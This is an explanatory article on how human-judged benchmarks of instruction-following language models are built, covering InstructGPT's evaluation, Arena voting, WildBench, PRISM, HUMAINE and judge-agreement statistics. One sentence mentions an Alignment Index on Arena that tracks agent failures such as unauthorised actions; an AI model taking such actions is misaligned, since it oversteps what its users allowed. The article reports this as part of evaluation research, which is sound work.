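# Human-Judged Benchmarks of Instruction-Following Language Models: How They Are Built, What They Measure and Whether They Predict User Satisfaction

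## What is a human-judged benchmark of instruction-following?

An instruction-following model is a language model trained to carry out requests in ordinary language, such as "shorten this letter" or "explain why my code crashes". Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A human-judged benchmark scores these models using people's judgements of their answers, or a method built to imitate those judgements. In some of these benchmarks, a judge decides which of two answers to the same instruction is better, which is called a pairwise comparison. In others, the judge gives an absolute rating, which is a grade for a single answer on a fixed scale.

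The best-known human-judged benchmark is Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes for its text leaderboard, which ranked 427 models. Much of the value of these benchmarks depends on whether people will be happier with the models that rank higher.

### Requests without an answer key

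Most benchmarks of language models have an answer key. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM-8K of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval of programming tasks that a computer marks by running the model's code against tests. Marking is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it. But people mostly ask language models for other things. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort a set of prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 18% were classification or question answering, and about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. One sample request, for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, has no correct answer to mark against.

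Researchers in translation and summarisation partly solve this by collecting a few reference answers and using a program to measure how close the model's answer comes to them. ROUGE-L counts the words that two texts share in the same order; BERTScore turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares those. In *HELM Instruct*, a benchmark from Stanford University, Zhang, Mai and colleagues give an example of how comparing answers to references fails for instructions. Someone asks for a weekend activity, and the reference answer is about doing sports. A model that recommends dinner with friends gets a very low score on both measures, though this is a good suggestion. Acceptable weekend plans tend to vary more than acceptable translations of a sentence, so a longer list of references would help only a little, and a person still has to judge whether the answer is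 good.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an influential account of what makes an AI assistant good in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for any details it needs. It also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it might suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of doubt, so that when it claims 80% confidence it is correct 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

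Askell and colleagues described these criteria as "at least somewhat subjective", not as measurements, and wrote that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and circumstances. The criteria can also conflict within one person's interests, as when a true answer hurts the feelings of the person who asked. Askell and colleagues suggested that this conflict may be superficial, because helping and not harming can both be defined as serving the person's best interest. That definition doesn't resolve conflicts between people, since an assistant cannot both help someone build a bomb and protect its victims. A benchmark that collects one person's opinion of each answer has the same problem, because the judge may not be someone the answer could hurt.

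The same researchers described a screen on which users saw two answers to their request and picked the more helpful and honest one, a format that later benchmarks popularized. Anthropic used these choices both to compare models and as training data. The question did not cover harmlessness, for which the researchers suggested a separate exercise with a similar screen, in which people try to provoke harmful answers.

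### The InstructGPT evaluation

OpenAI adopted a similar framework a few months later. Its GPT-3 model had learned only to predict the next piece of text, and it often continued an instruction instead of carrying it out. When given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to train on. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to build a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

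To evaluate InstructGPT, the researchers took prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors chose between answers, graded the overall quality of each from 1 to 7, and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it invented facts and whether it kept to explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." They preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). When the researchers helped GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples before each prompt, that figure fell to 71% (±4 points). Contractors also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

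The contractors who judged these answers had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked with a new group of contractors, who preferred its answers at about the same rate but came from the same hiring platforms. The more serious problem is that none of the judges had written the prompts. They had to guess from the text alone what a customer wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that they could guess wrong. The 85% therefore reflects what paid judges preferred under OpenAI's guidelines, which prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

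### Four kinds of benchmark

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies benchmarks by whether their questions are a fixed set (static) or keep being replaced with new ones (live), and by whether their scores are based on known right answers (ground truth) or human preference. Human preference here includes machine approximations of it.

| | Ground truth | Preference |
|---|---|---|
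| **Static questions** | MMLU, GSM-8K, HumanEval | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, HELM Instruct |
| **Live questions** | Codeforces programming contests | Arena |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval count as preference benchmarks even though no person has to read the answers. A strong language model, originally GPT-4, judges them, and AlpacaEval compares every candidate with one fixed reference model. HELM Instruct, which Chiang and colleagues do not list, belongs in the same category and uses absolute ratings from both people and language models. The questions in any static test may turn up in training data, and a good score may then reflect memory. Live questions largely avoid this problem, but nobody can rerun exactly the same test on a later model.

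Two newer measures use live requests but fit neither column of this scheme well. In June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it draws on signs such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, as well as preference votes. An Alignment Index, built from failures such as unauthorised actions, followed in October.

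### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena writes their own request, which can be of any kind, and two unnamed models answer side by side. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one of the models is open to the public, while the other may be an unreleased model that its developer wants to test early. The visitor can continue the conversation with both until a difference emerges, and then presses one of four buttons: the first answer is better, the second is better, "tie", or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site draws a new pair for the next vote, even within the same chat.

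Arena hides the models' names because voters who know that an answer came from a favourite company may vote for the company. The ranking counts only votes cast before the names appear and excludes votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard, which uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn wins and losses into scores.

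In *How It Works*, Arena asks voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", without listing any criteria. Chiang and colleagues chose this form because it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one marking scheme, and voters can compare two answers without one. However, a vote for the first answer does not show whether it was good or only less bad than the second. The exception is the fourth button, which is for voters who find that both answers "aren't up to your standards", in LMArena's words.

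Some Arena votes now come from people who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. These votes come from conversations already under way, with longer and harder requests and more coding. Arena discards cases in which the user skips the vote, so every counted vote is a choice of one answer over the other.

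### Obeying, winning and satisfying

Saying that a model "follows instructions well" can mean that it obeys the explicit constraints in a request, that a judge prefers its answers to another model's, or that users are satisfied with it in their own use.

Suppose a tenant asks three language models to "write a text to my landlord, under 40 words, asking him to fix the boiler." The first returns 31 words that demand a repair within a day and threaten a lawyer. This meets the limit, but the tenant gets on well with the landlord and would never send it. The second returns 90 courteous words, with the date the boiler failed and several times for a visit. A hired judge who compares the two picks the second as more considerate and complete, even though it breaks the only explicit rule. The tenant has to rewrite it because this landlord ignores long messages. The third returns 43 friendly words.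 It fails a strict word count, and the judge ranks it below the 90-word version because it has less detail, but the tenant sends it unchanged and the boiler is fixed that day.

A program can check the word limit and a panel of contractors can supply the preference, but both are done without access to the tenant's reasons. Arena partly solves this problem by having the person who made the request judge the responses. But Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and people who are testing models may not need what they ask for. Even a voter who does need the message can judge it before sending it, and so before learning whether it works.

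Satisfaction also differs from usefulness. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the international standard for usability, which includes satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency. It cites an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu for sorting items into categories, although the one-level menu was much faster to use and led to fewer errors. The paper suggests that, similarly, how much people like an assistant's email drafts may not match how much time the drafts save.

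### Terms for weighing the evidence

Studies of whether models that win votes also satisfy users rely on the concepts of reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated by the same judge or a different one. It can be low. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome measured separately, such as satisfaction. A benchmark can be highly reliable and still fail to predict satisfaction if its judges agree about something that users do not care about.

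Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of crowdworkers and found a correlation of 0.66 across individual answers, but 0.85 after averaging the ratings within each of seven sets of instructions. Averaging cancels much of the error in single judgements, so a judge that is unreliable on individual answers can still give a fair estimate of a model's overall standing. However, seven averages are very few points from which to calculate a correlation.

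A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. InstructGPT's 85%, give or take 3 percentage points, is an interval from 82% to 88%. The interval accounts for chance variation in the prompts and judgements, but not for the possibility that the contractors wanted something different from the customers.

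An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person, usually on written instructions like those a human judge would get. A reward model is a model trained on human judgements or user reactions to predict how people will judge an answer. OpenAI's version gave each answer a number *r*, and the probability that a labeller would prefer answer A to answer B was

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

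If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a labeller will prefer the first, and if the first leads by 1, the chance is about 73%. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices had not been used in training, the predictions were right 69.6% of the time, not far below the labellers' rate of agreement with each other, which was about 73%. Developers train language models to produce responses that reward models score highly, so the judgements used to score a model on a preference benchmark are often of the same kind as those used to train it.

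## Where do the test instructions come from?

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on requests from its own customers. Most benchmark builders have no customers, so they need another source. MT-Bench uses instructions written by its creators, while AlpacaEval pools instructions from older datasets. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses requests selected from records of real chats. For User Reported Scenarios, presented in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked 712 people to share recent conversations with whichever assistants they used. Arena's voters write the instructions themselves.

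| Source | Example | Size | Languages | Turns per conversation | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | MT-Bench | 80 | English | 2 | Researchers write questions for eight kinds of task |
| Pooled from older datasets | AlpacaEval | 805 | English | 1 | Instructions from five sources, some of them machine-written |
| Selected from chat logs | WildBench | 1,024 | English | Up to 5 | Filters remove easy and repeated requests; people review the rest |
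| Reported by users | User Reported Scenarios | 1,846 | English, Chinese | 1 | The first valid question in each reported conversation |
| Typed live by voters | Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 149 languages | 1.3 on average | Voters type whatever they like |

A turn here is one request and its reply.

Researchers who write an instruction know what it tests, but they have to guess what people ask for. Pooling instructions from several test sets doesn't solve this problem. Lin and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's 805 pooled instructions included more than 20 recipe requests and questions as simple as "What is the capital of Australia?" Usage logs and user reports contain real requests, but only from people who used a particular service or agreed to take part.

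Writing test instructions is still useful when logs lack the necessary information. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains travel requests written with hidden preferences, which a simulated user reveals indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. A log would contain the remark but not the preference behind it, so nobody could check whether the model had understood.

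### From a million chats to 1,024 tasks

WildBench takes its requests from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,054,528 conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, which anyone could use without an account after agreeing to share their chats. Conversations averaged about 2.5 turns. English made up 53% of the turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for help with writing, including fiction, and 7% were for coding. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' turns as toxic, mostly for sexual content, which may partly reflect the free, anonymous access.

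Lin and colleagues first removed requests shorter than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 3,000, along with conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. They then discarded near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that a few heavy users could not dominate the test.

To find difficult requests, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rate how much knowledge and reasoning each one needed, on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". They dropped a request only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They then drew 1,500 of the remaining requests, keeping the mix of task types close to WildChat's, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones. The final 1,024 requests average 978 characters, compared with 165 for AlpacaEval's instructions. Their topics resemble WildChat's,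 but they are harder than its typical request and exclude languages that make up nearly half of its volume.

Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit's effect on the global economy, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for this task covers whether the essay is long enough, uses poetic language and includes the historical references.

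GPT-4 Turbo then judges the answers in two ways:

- **WB-Score** is an absolute rating. The judge works through the checklist, notes strengths and weaknesses, and gives a grade from 1 to 10. The researchers subtract 5 and double the result, so a borderline answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 10.
- **WB-Reward** uses pairwise comparisons with three fixed models of different strengths. An answer earns 1 point if it is much better than the fixed model's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 if it is worse. Because LLM judges tend to favour long answers, a slight win can become a tie if the winner is longer by more than a set number of characters.

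Lin and colleagues compared the results with Arena's scores on hard English prompts from May 2024. WB-Reward had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena across the six strongest models and 0.97 across all 14, and the length rule made almost no difference. AlpacaEval's length-adjusted score, despite its simple questions, had a correlation of 0.95 across all 14 models, but 0.89 across the top six. Quite different tests can put models in nearly the same order when the models differ widely in quality, and six models are too few to show precisely how much better WB-Reward is at ranking the strongest ones. The high correlation is good evidence that WildBench can reproduce this Arena ranking cheaply. But both use difficult English requests from people on the web, so it is little evidence of how models would rank on other kinds of requests.

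### What people type into Arena

In Arena's data up to January 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Most votes followed a single exchange. The prompts covered varied topics. An automatic sorting produced 600 clusters, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

The prompts also varied in how well they separated strong models from weak ones. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on game programming in Python, but 53% on film recommendations. A benchmark made up mostly of requests for film recommendations would have made the two models look almost equal.

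Arena's newest public release of prompts covers April to July 2025 and contains 135,634 votes. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described it as the latest. Arena has since published the history of its leaderboards, but that dataset contains scores, not prompts. Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026, but outside researchers know much less about current voters than that total suggests because they lack recent prompts.

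The biggest change since January 2024 is in the language of the prompts. LMArena (2025) found that just over half of recent prompts were in English, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists Polish, Russian and Chinese as the next most common languages. *Search Arena* (2025) found a similar English share, 58%, in the site's separate section for models that search the web.

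LMArena also reported more coding prompts and hard prompts (the latter about a third of the total), and fewer maths and creative writing prompts. These trends are harder to interpret because the site had changed the language model that sorts prompts into categories. LMArena attributes most of an apparent fall in instruction-following prompts to the new model's stricter labelling, and the change may have affected other categories too.

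In an independent analysis of the same release, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Defines "Best"?* that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* reports a similar share for software and IT, about 28%, along with 25% for writing and language and 17% for the sciences. A prompt can belong to more than one of these categories.

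Some voters were testing the models. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a question that language models are known to get wrong, and more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, compared with about 73% of battles overall. Jung and colleagues regard many of the choices in greeting battles as arbitrary, though some voters may have preferred one model's tone. Greetings probably have little effect on the ranking, because Arena removes duplicate greetings before it calculates scores.

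### How this compares with ordinary use

Developers have data on far more ordinary use than Arena does, and some now publish figures. Each company's figures cover only its own users, so the comparison with Arena is imperfect, but it shows several large differences.

The first difference is in topics. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use in 2025, which left about a fifth for everything else, including programming. On Arena, programming alone accounts for around 30% of prompts. Arena therefore over-represents programming compared with ordinary chat, but it may not compared with all use of language models, because much programming now happens in separate tools. OpenAI notes that its ongoing usage data, most recently for September 2026, exclude business accounts and its coding product Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use.

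The mix of languages differs too. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. None of these three is among the four most common languages in Arena's 2025 release. Arena's English share is only somewhat too high, but the rest of its votes come from an unusual selection of countries. WildBench, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval include only English.

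Conversations are also longer in ordinary use. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude website in April and May 2026. Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and gave the researchers only grouped results. The average length ranged from 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences to 12.4 for those with the highest stakes. Some researchers count a request and its reply as two turns, but even if these figures are halved, the shortest group averages more than three exchanges, compared with 1.3 on Arena in January 2024. Short conversations are also common in older chat logs. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that over 60% of WildChat conversations consisted of a single request and reply.

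Conversation length matters because people often need an assistant to correct itself. Shao and colleagues found some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, in about half of the Claude conversations, and users tried to recover in 79% of those. A judge who sees only one answer can't assess how the model handles a complaint about it. In Arena's 2025 data, about 30% of votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, but the models change after each vote, so these later votes are often about how one model responds to another model's mistakes.

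Requests with serious consequences are probably under-represented as well. The labelling software put 12% of the Claude conversations that involved a task in the highest tier, which includes contracts, regulatory filings and financial decisions. Arena's users must agree to let it publish what they type, and WildChat's users had to accept similar terms, so someone with a real contract to check has good reason to go elsewhere.

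A benchmark cannot correct all this just by giving more weight to the neglected topics, because people who use different services evidently differ in how they write, even when they ask for the same sort of thing. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a program to guess which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's words. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. They then took pairs of collections and matched them on topic, purpose, length and the way users followed up. The program's accuracy at telling the two apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%.

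### How the mix of requests can reverse a ranking

Suppose that voters prefer model A to model B on 60% of coding requests, but on only 45% of requests for advice. There are no ties. If *c* is the share of coding requests, A's overall win rate is

0.60*c* + 0.45(1 − *c*).

On a site where half the requests are for coding, A wins 52.5% of the votes and ranks first, but on a site where a fifth are for coding, it wins 48% and ranks second. A ranks first only when coding makes up more than a third of the requests. The models and the voters' opinions of each answer are the same on both sites, and only the mix of requests differs. Collecting more votes on the first site would narrow the confidence interval around 52.5%, but it would not make that figure more relevant to people who mostly want advice.

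Model rankings on Arena depend on the type of prompt. Jung and colleagues divided Arena's 2025 prompts into 53 mid-level categories and ranked the models separately in each. The correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

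Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the categories they care about, weight each one and see the resulting ranking. A company that wants a model for one kind of work should prefer such a ranking to the overall one. But narrow categories contain few votes, so their rankings are less certain. MiniMax-M1's success in mathematics, for example, rests on 138 wins and 30 losses. The votes within a category also still come from Arena's users. If those users ask for advice differently from the company's customers, as Suh and Chang's results suggest they might, A's 45% on advice may be wrong for those customers.

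### Fresh prompts and fixed prompts

Live requests guard against memorised answers better when more of them are new. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts did not closely resemble any prompt from an earlier day. Fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. The repeated prompts were mostly greetings, requests that one person tried on several pairs of models, and well-known test questions, which became more common when a new model came out.

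*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises the concern that developers can train a model on the kinds of request Arena's voters tend to make, even when the prompts are new.

Fresh prompts also make it harder to compare models fairly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts in the 2025 release almost never recur across different pairs of models. One model may therefore get harder requests than another, and only a large number of votes evens this out. With WildBench, a researcher can give a new model the same 1,024 tasks that an older one completed and compare the two task by task. Different questions then cannot explain a change in score, though a different judge could. Lin and colleagues estimate that a WB-Score costs $5 and takes ten minutes.

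Some benchmarks try to combine the two advantages. LMSYS (2024) built Arena-Hard as a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena, and lists new and unseen prompts among the properties a good benchmark needs. Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of the public version of WildChat for use in WildBench. This prevents developers who train on WildChat from accidentally training on the test tasks. Lin and colleagues planned regular updates to WildBench and released two versions in the spring of 2024.

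Each update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones and requires good logs. WildChat has become less dependable as a source. A larger edition extends to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later traffic, much of which did not look like conversation. The paper used only the chats from before September 2024.

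## Who judges the answers, and how far do judges agree?

Most benchmarks use judges from one of four groups: paid crowd workers who have passed a screening test, volunteers who visit a site such as Arena, panels that researchers recruit to resemble a population, and experts in the subject of the request. Each group tends to notice different faults.

Screened crowd workers, like the contractors who judged InstructGPT, can learn a set of guidelines and apply it to thousands of answers. They can tell when a summary exceeds its word limit or a reply is rude, but they usually can't check whether a tax calculation is right. They may also misread the purpose of a request because they didn't write it.

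Arena's visitors judge answers to their own requests, so they know whether an answer fits their situation. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard to catch a mistake that is stated confidently. Their votes are also anonymous, so nobody can tell whether, for example, older voters prefer different models.

Recruited panels solve that last problem, because researchers record each person's age, country and other details and can weight the results to match a census. But panel members are still mostly laypeople, and they talk to the models for pay.

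Expert judges can find a wrong figure in a spreadsheet or a missing clause in a contract, but they are slow and expensive. Their preferences may also differ from those of the intended readers. For example, a doctor and a patient can reasonably prefer different explanations of the same diagnosis.

### Arena's voters and the fact-checkers

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues tested how well Arena's votes matched more careful judgements. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. The experts had to check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

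Voters agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of battles, depending on the expert and the match-up. The experts agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 ones. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to requests with no single right answer. They thought voters agreed less often with experts mainly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

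The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, and the requests could be about anything, so their advantage probably came more from checking the answers than from specialist knowledge. Both experts chose GPT-4 Turbo more often than the voters did, which is consistent with voters missing some of the weaker models' errors.

### Agreement by chance

Raw percentages like these can be misleading, because two judges will sometimes agree even if they pick at random. If each picks either answer half the time, both pick the first answer in a quarter of cases and both pick the second in another quarter, so they agree 50% of the time. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement:

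chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Agreement of 80% then becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Chance agreement is higher when both judges favour the same side. In the battles against Llama 2 13B, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time and one of the experts chose it 89% of the time. Two people picking at random at those rates would both choose GPT-4 Turbo in 73% of battles and both choose Llama in 2%, and so would agree on 75%. The voters and this expert actually agreed on 73%. The same calculation for every pair of judges gives these estimates:

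| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 74% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83% | 71% | 0.42 |
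| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79% | 76% | 0.16 |

The calculation treats every verdict as a choice of one model, so ties could shift these figures. With so few battles, each figure could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

When one model is much better, most of the agreement comes from easy cases, and few hard cases remain to show whether judges notice the same things, so a figure near zero does not mean that voters were guessing. Voters and experts all preferred GPT-4 Turbo in both match-ups, so the votes put the models in the right order. But the study gives little reason to think that a single vote matches a careful judgement. It also does not show that voters and experts would agree about two models of nearly equal quality, as is usual at the top of a leaderboard.

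### Mistakes, inconsistency and taste

Judges may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they are inconsistent, or because they have different preferences. A fact check can often reveal a mistake. Inconsistency and different preferences are harder to tell apart because they can produce the same votes.

Suppose that model A gets 60% of the votes against model B. Every judge might be undecided and pick A with a probability of 60%, or 60% of people might always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In both cases, two randomly chosen judges agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Researchers can tell the cases apart only by asking the same judges again, because undecided judges repeat their choice 52% of the time, while judges with firm preferences always repeat it. If everyone is given model A, users lose little if they are undecided, but 40% get the model they like less if their preferences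 are firm.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people are often inconsistent in their own judgements. In one experiment, 530 people chatted with four assistants built on Meta's Llama models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the four assistants. People gave their highest rating to the assistant they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Picking at random would give 25%, so the chance-corrected agreement was about 0.58. The assistants were similar, which made close calls likely. But people gave both judgements in the same sitting, and a second judgement months later, when they might have become stricter, would probably match less well.

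Differences in taste matter most when a request has no right answer. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Voters had picked a winner in 79% of these battles, but when two annotators reread 50 of them, they found both answers acceptable in more than 92%. The researchers had already removed battles in which the voter called both answers bad, which raises this figure.

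GPT-4o then suggested reasons why someone might prefer each answer. It gave much the same reasons for preferring the winners as for preferring the losers. Length and detail, for example, counted in an answer's favour in some battles and against it in others. Jia and colleagues concluded that people have no unified preferences on such requests. This goes further than their evidence, because the reasons came not from the voters but from a language model that had to give reasons for preferring each answer. The requests also differed, and the same person can want a long story and a short birthday message.

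Jia and colleagues built a leaderboard that lets users choose topics and describe the answers they like, and a reward model then ranks the language models accordingly. Switching the stated preference from long answers to short ones almost reversed the ranking (the correlation between the two orders was −0.83). A ranking that averages users' preferences could therefore serve people with strong views on length badly, although opposite instructions were almost bound to have this effect on the ranking.

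### PRISM's participants from 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries to find out how much a ranking depends on who is asked. The participants included samples from the UK and the US chosen to resemble each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own requests, some on personal values or controversial subjects. They rated up to four answers at a time, drawn from a pool of 21 models, each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

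The rankings depended on which people were sampled. PaLM 2, a Google model, ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. The rankings also changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything.

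Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their requests were nearly identical, so the differences don't arise only because groups ask about different things. In one set of these requests, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than in Arena's data. The people and the requests were different, and PRISM's models also had to answer in 50 words or fewer, which may have hurt models that are good at giving detailed answers.

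No model was most people's favorite. When Americans compared their country's most popular model with three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the whole US sample at least as well as those chosen by representative groups of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off, which an average over everyone would not have shown. PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so it probably understates how much tastes vary around the world.

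### HUMAINE's panel

HUMAINE is a leaderboard from Prolific, the company through which PRISM recruited its participants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe how it works. Prolific recruits people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person chooses a topic and chats with two unnamed models, which receive the same messages, for at least three turns. They then pick the better model, or declare a tie, on five questions:

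- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapts to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- which model is better overall.

A statistical model estimates each language model's general strength and an adjustment for each group, and then weights the groups to match census figures.

The paper covers 23,404 participants and 28 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but rankings clearly varied with the judges' age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these differences must be due to chance, especially among models with nearly equal scores. But the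 groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why rankings varied so much more by age than by politics or ethnicity.

Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on which model was better overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversations gave participants too little evidence to judge. The most common topics were health, sport, technology and cooking.

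The latest results, in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, run to June 2026 and cover 51 models and 23,707 people. Gemini models ranked highest. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. Some models' ranks still differed by three to four places between the US and the UK. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's best model ranked higher in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked higher in the UK.

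These findings are compatible. Suppose that 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer model A to model B. Guessing people's votes from their nationality would be right only 52% of the time, but the two countries' leaderboards would rank the models in opposite orders. A group ranking can therefore be useful to a company with customers in one country, even though it is a poor guide to what any one customer prefers.

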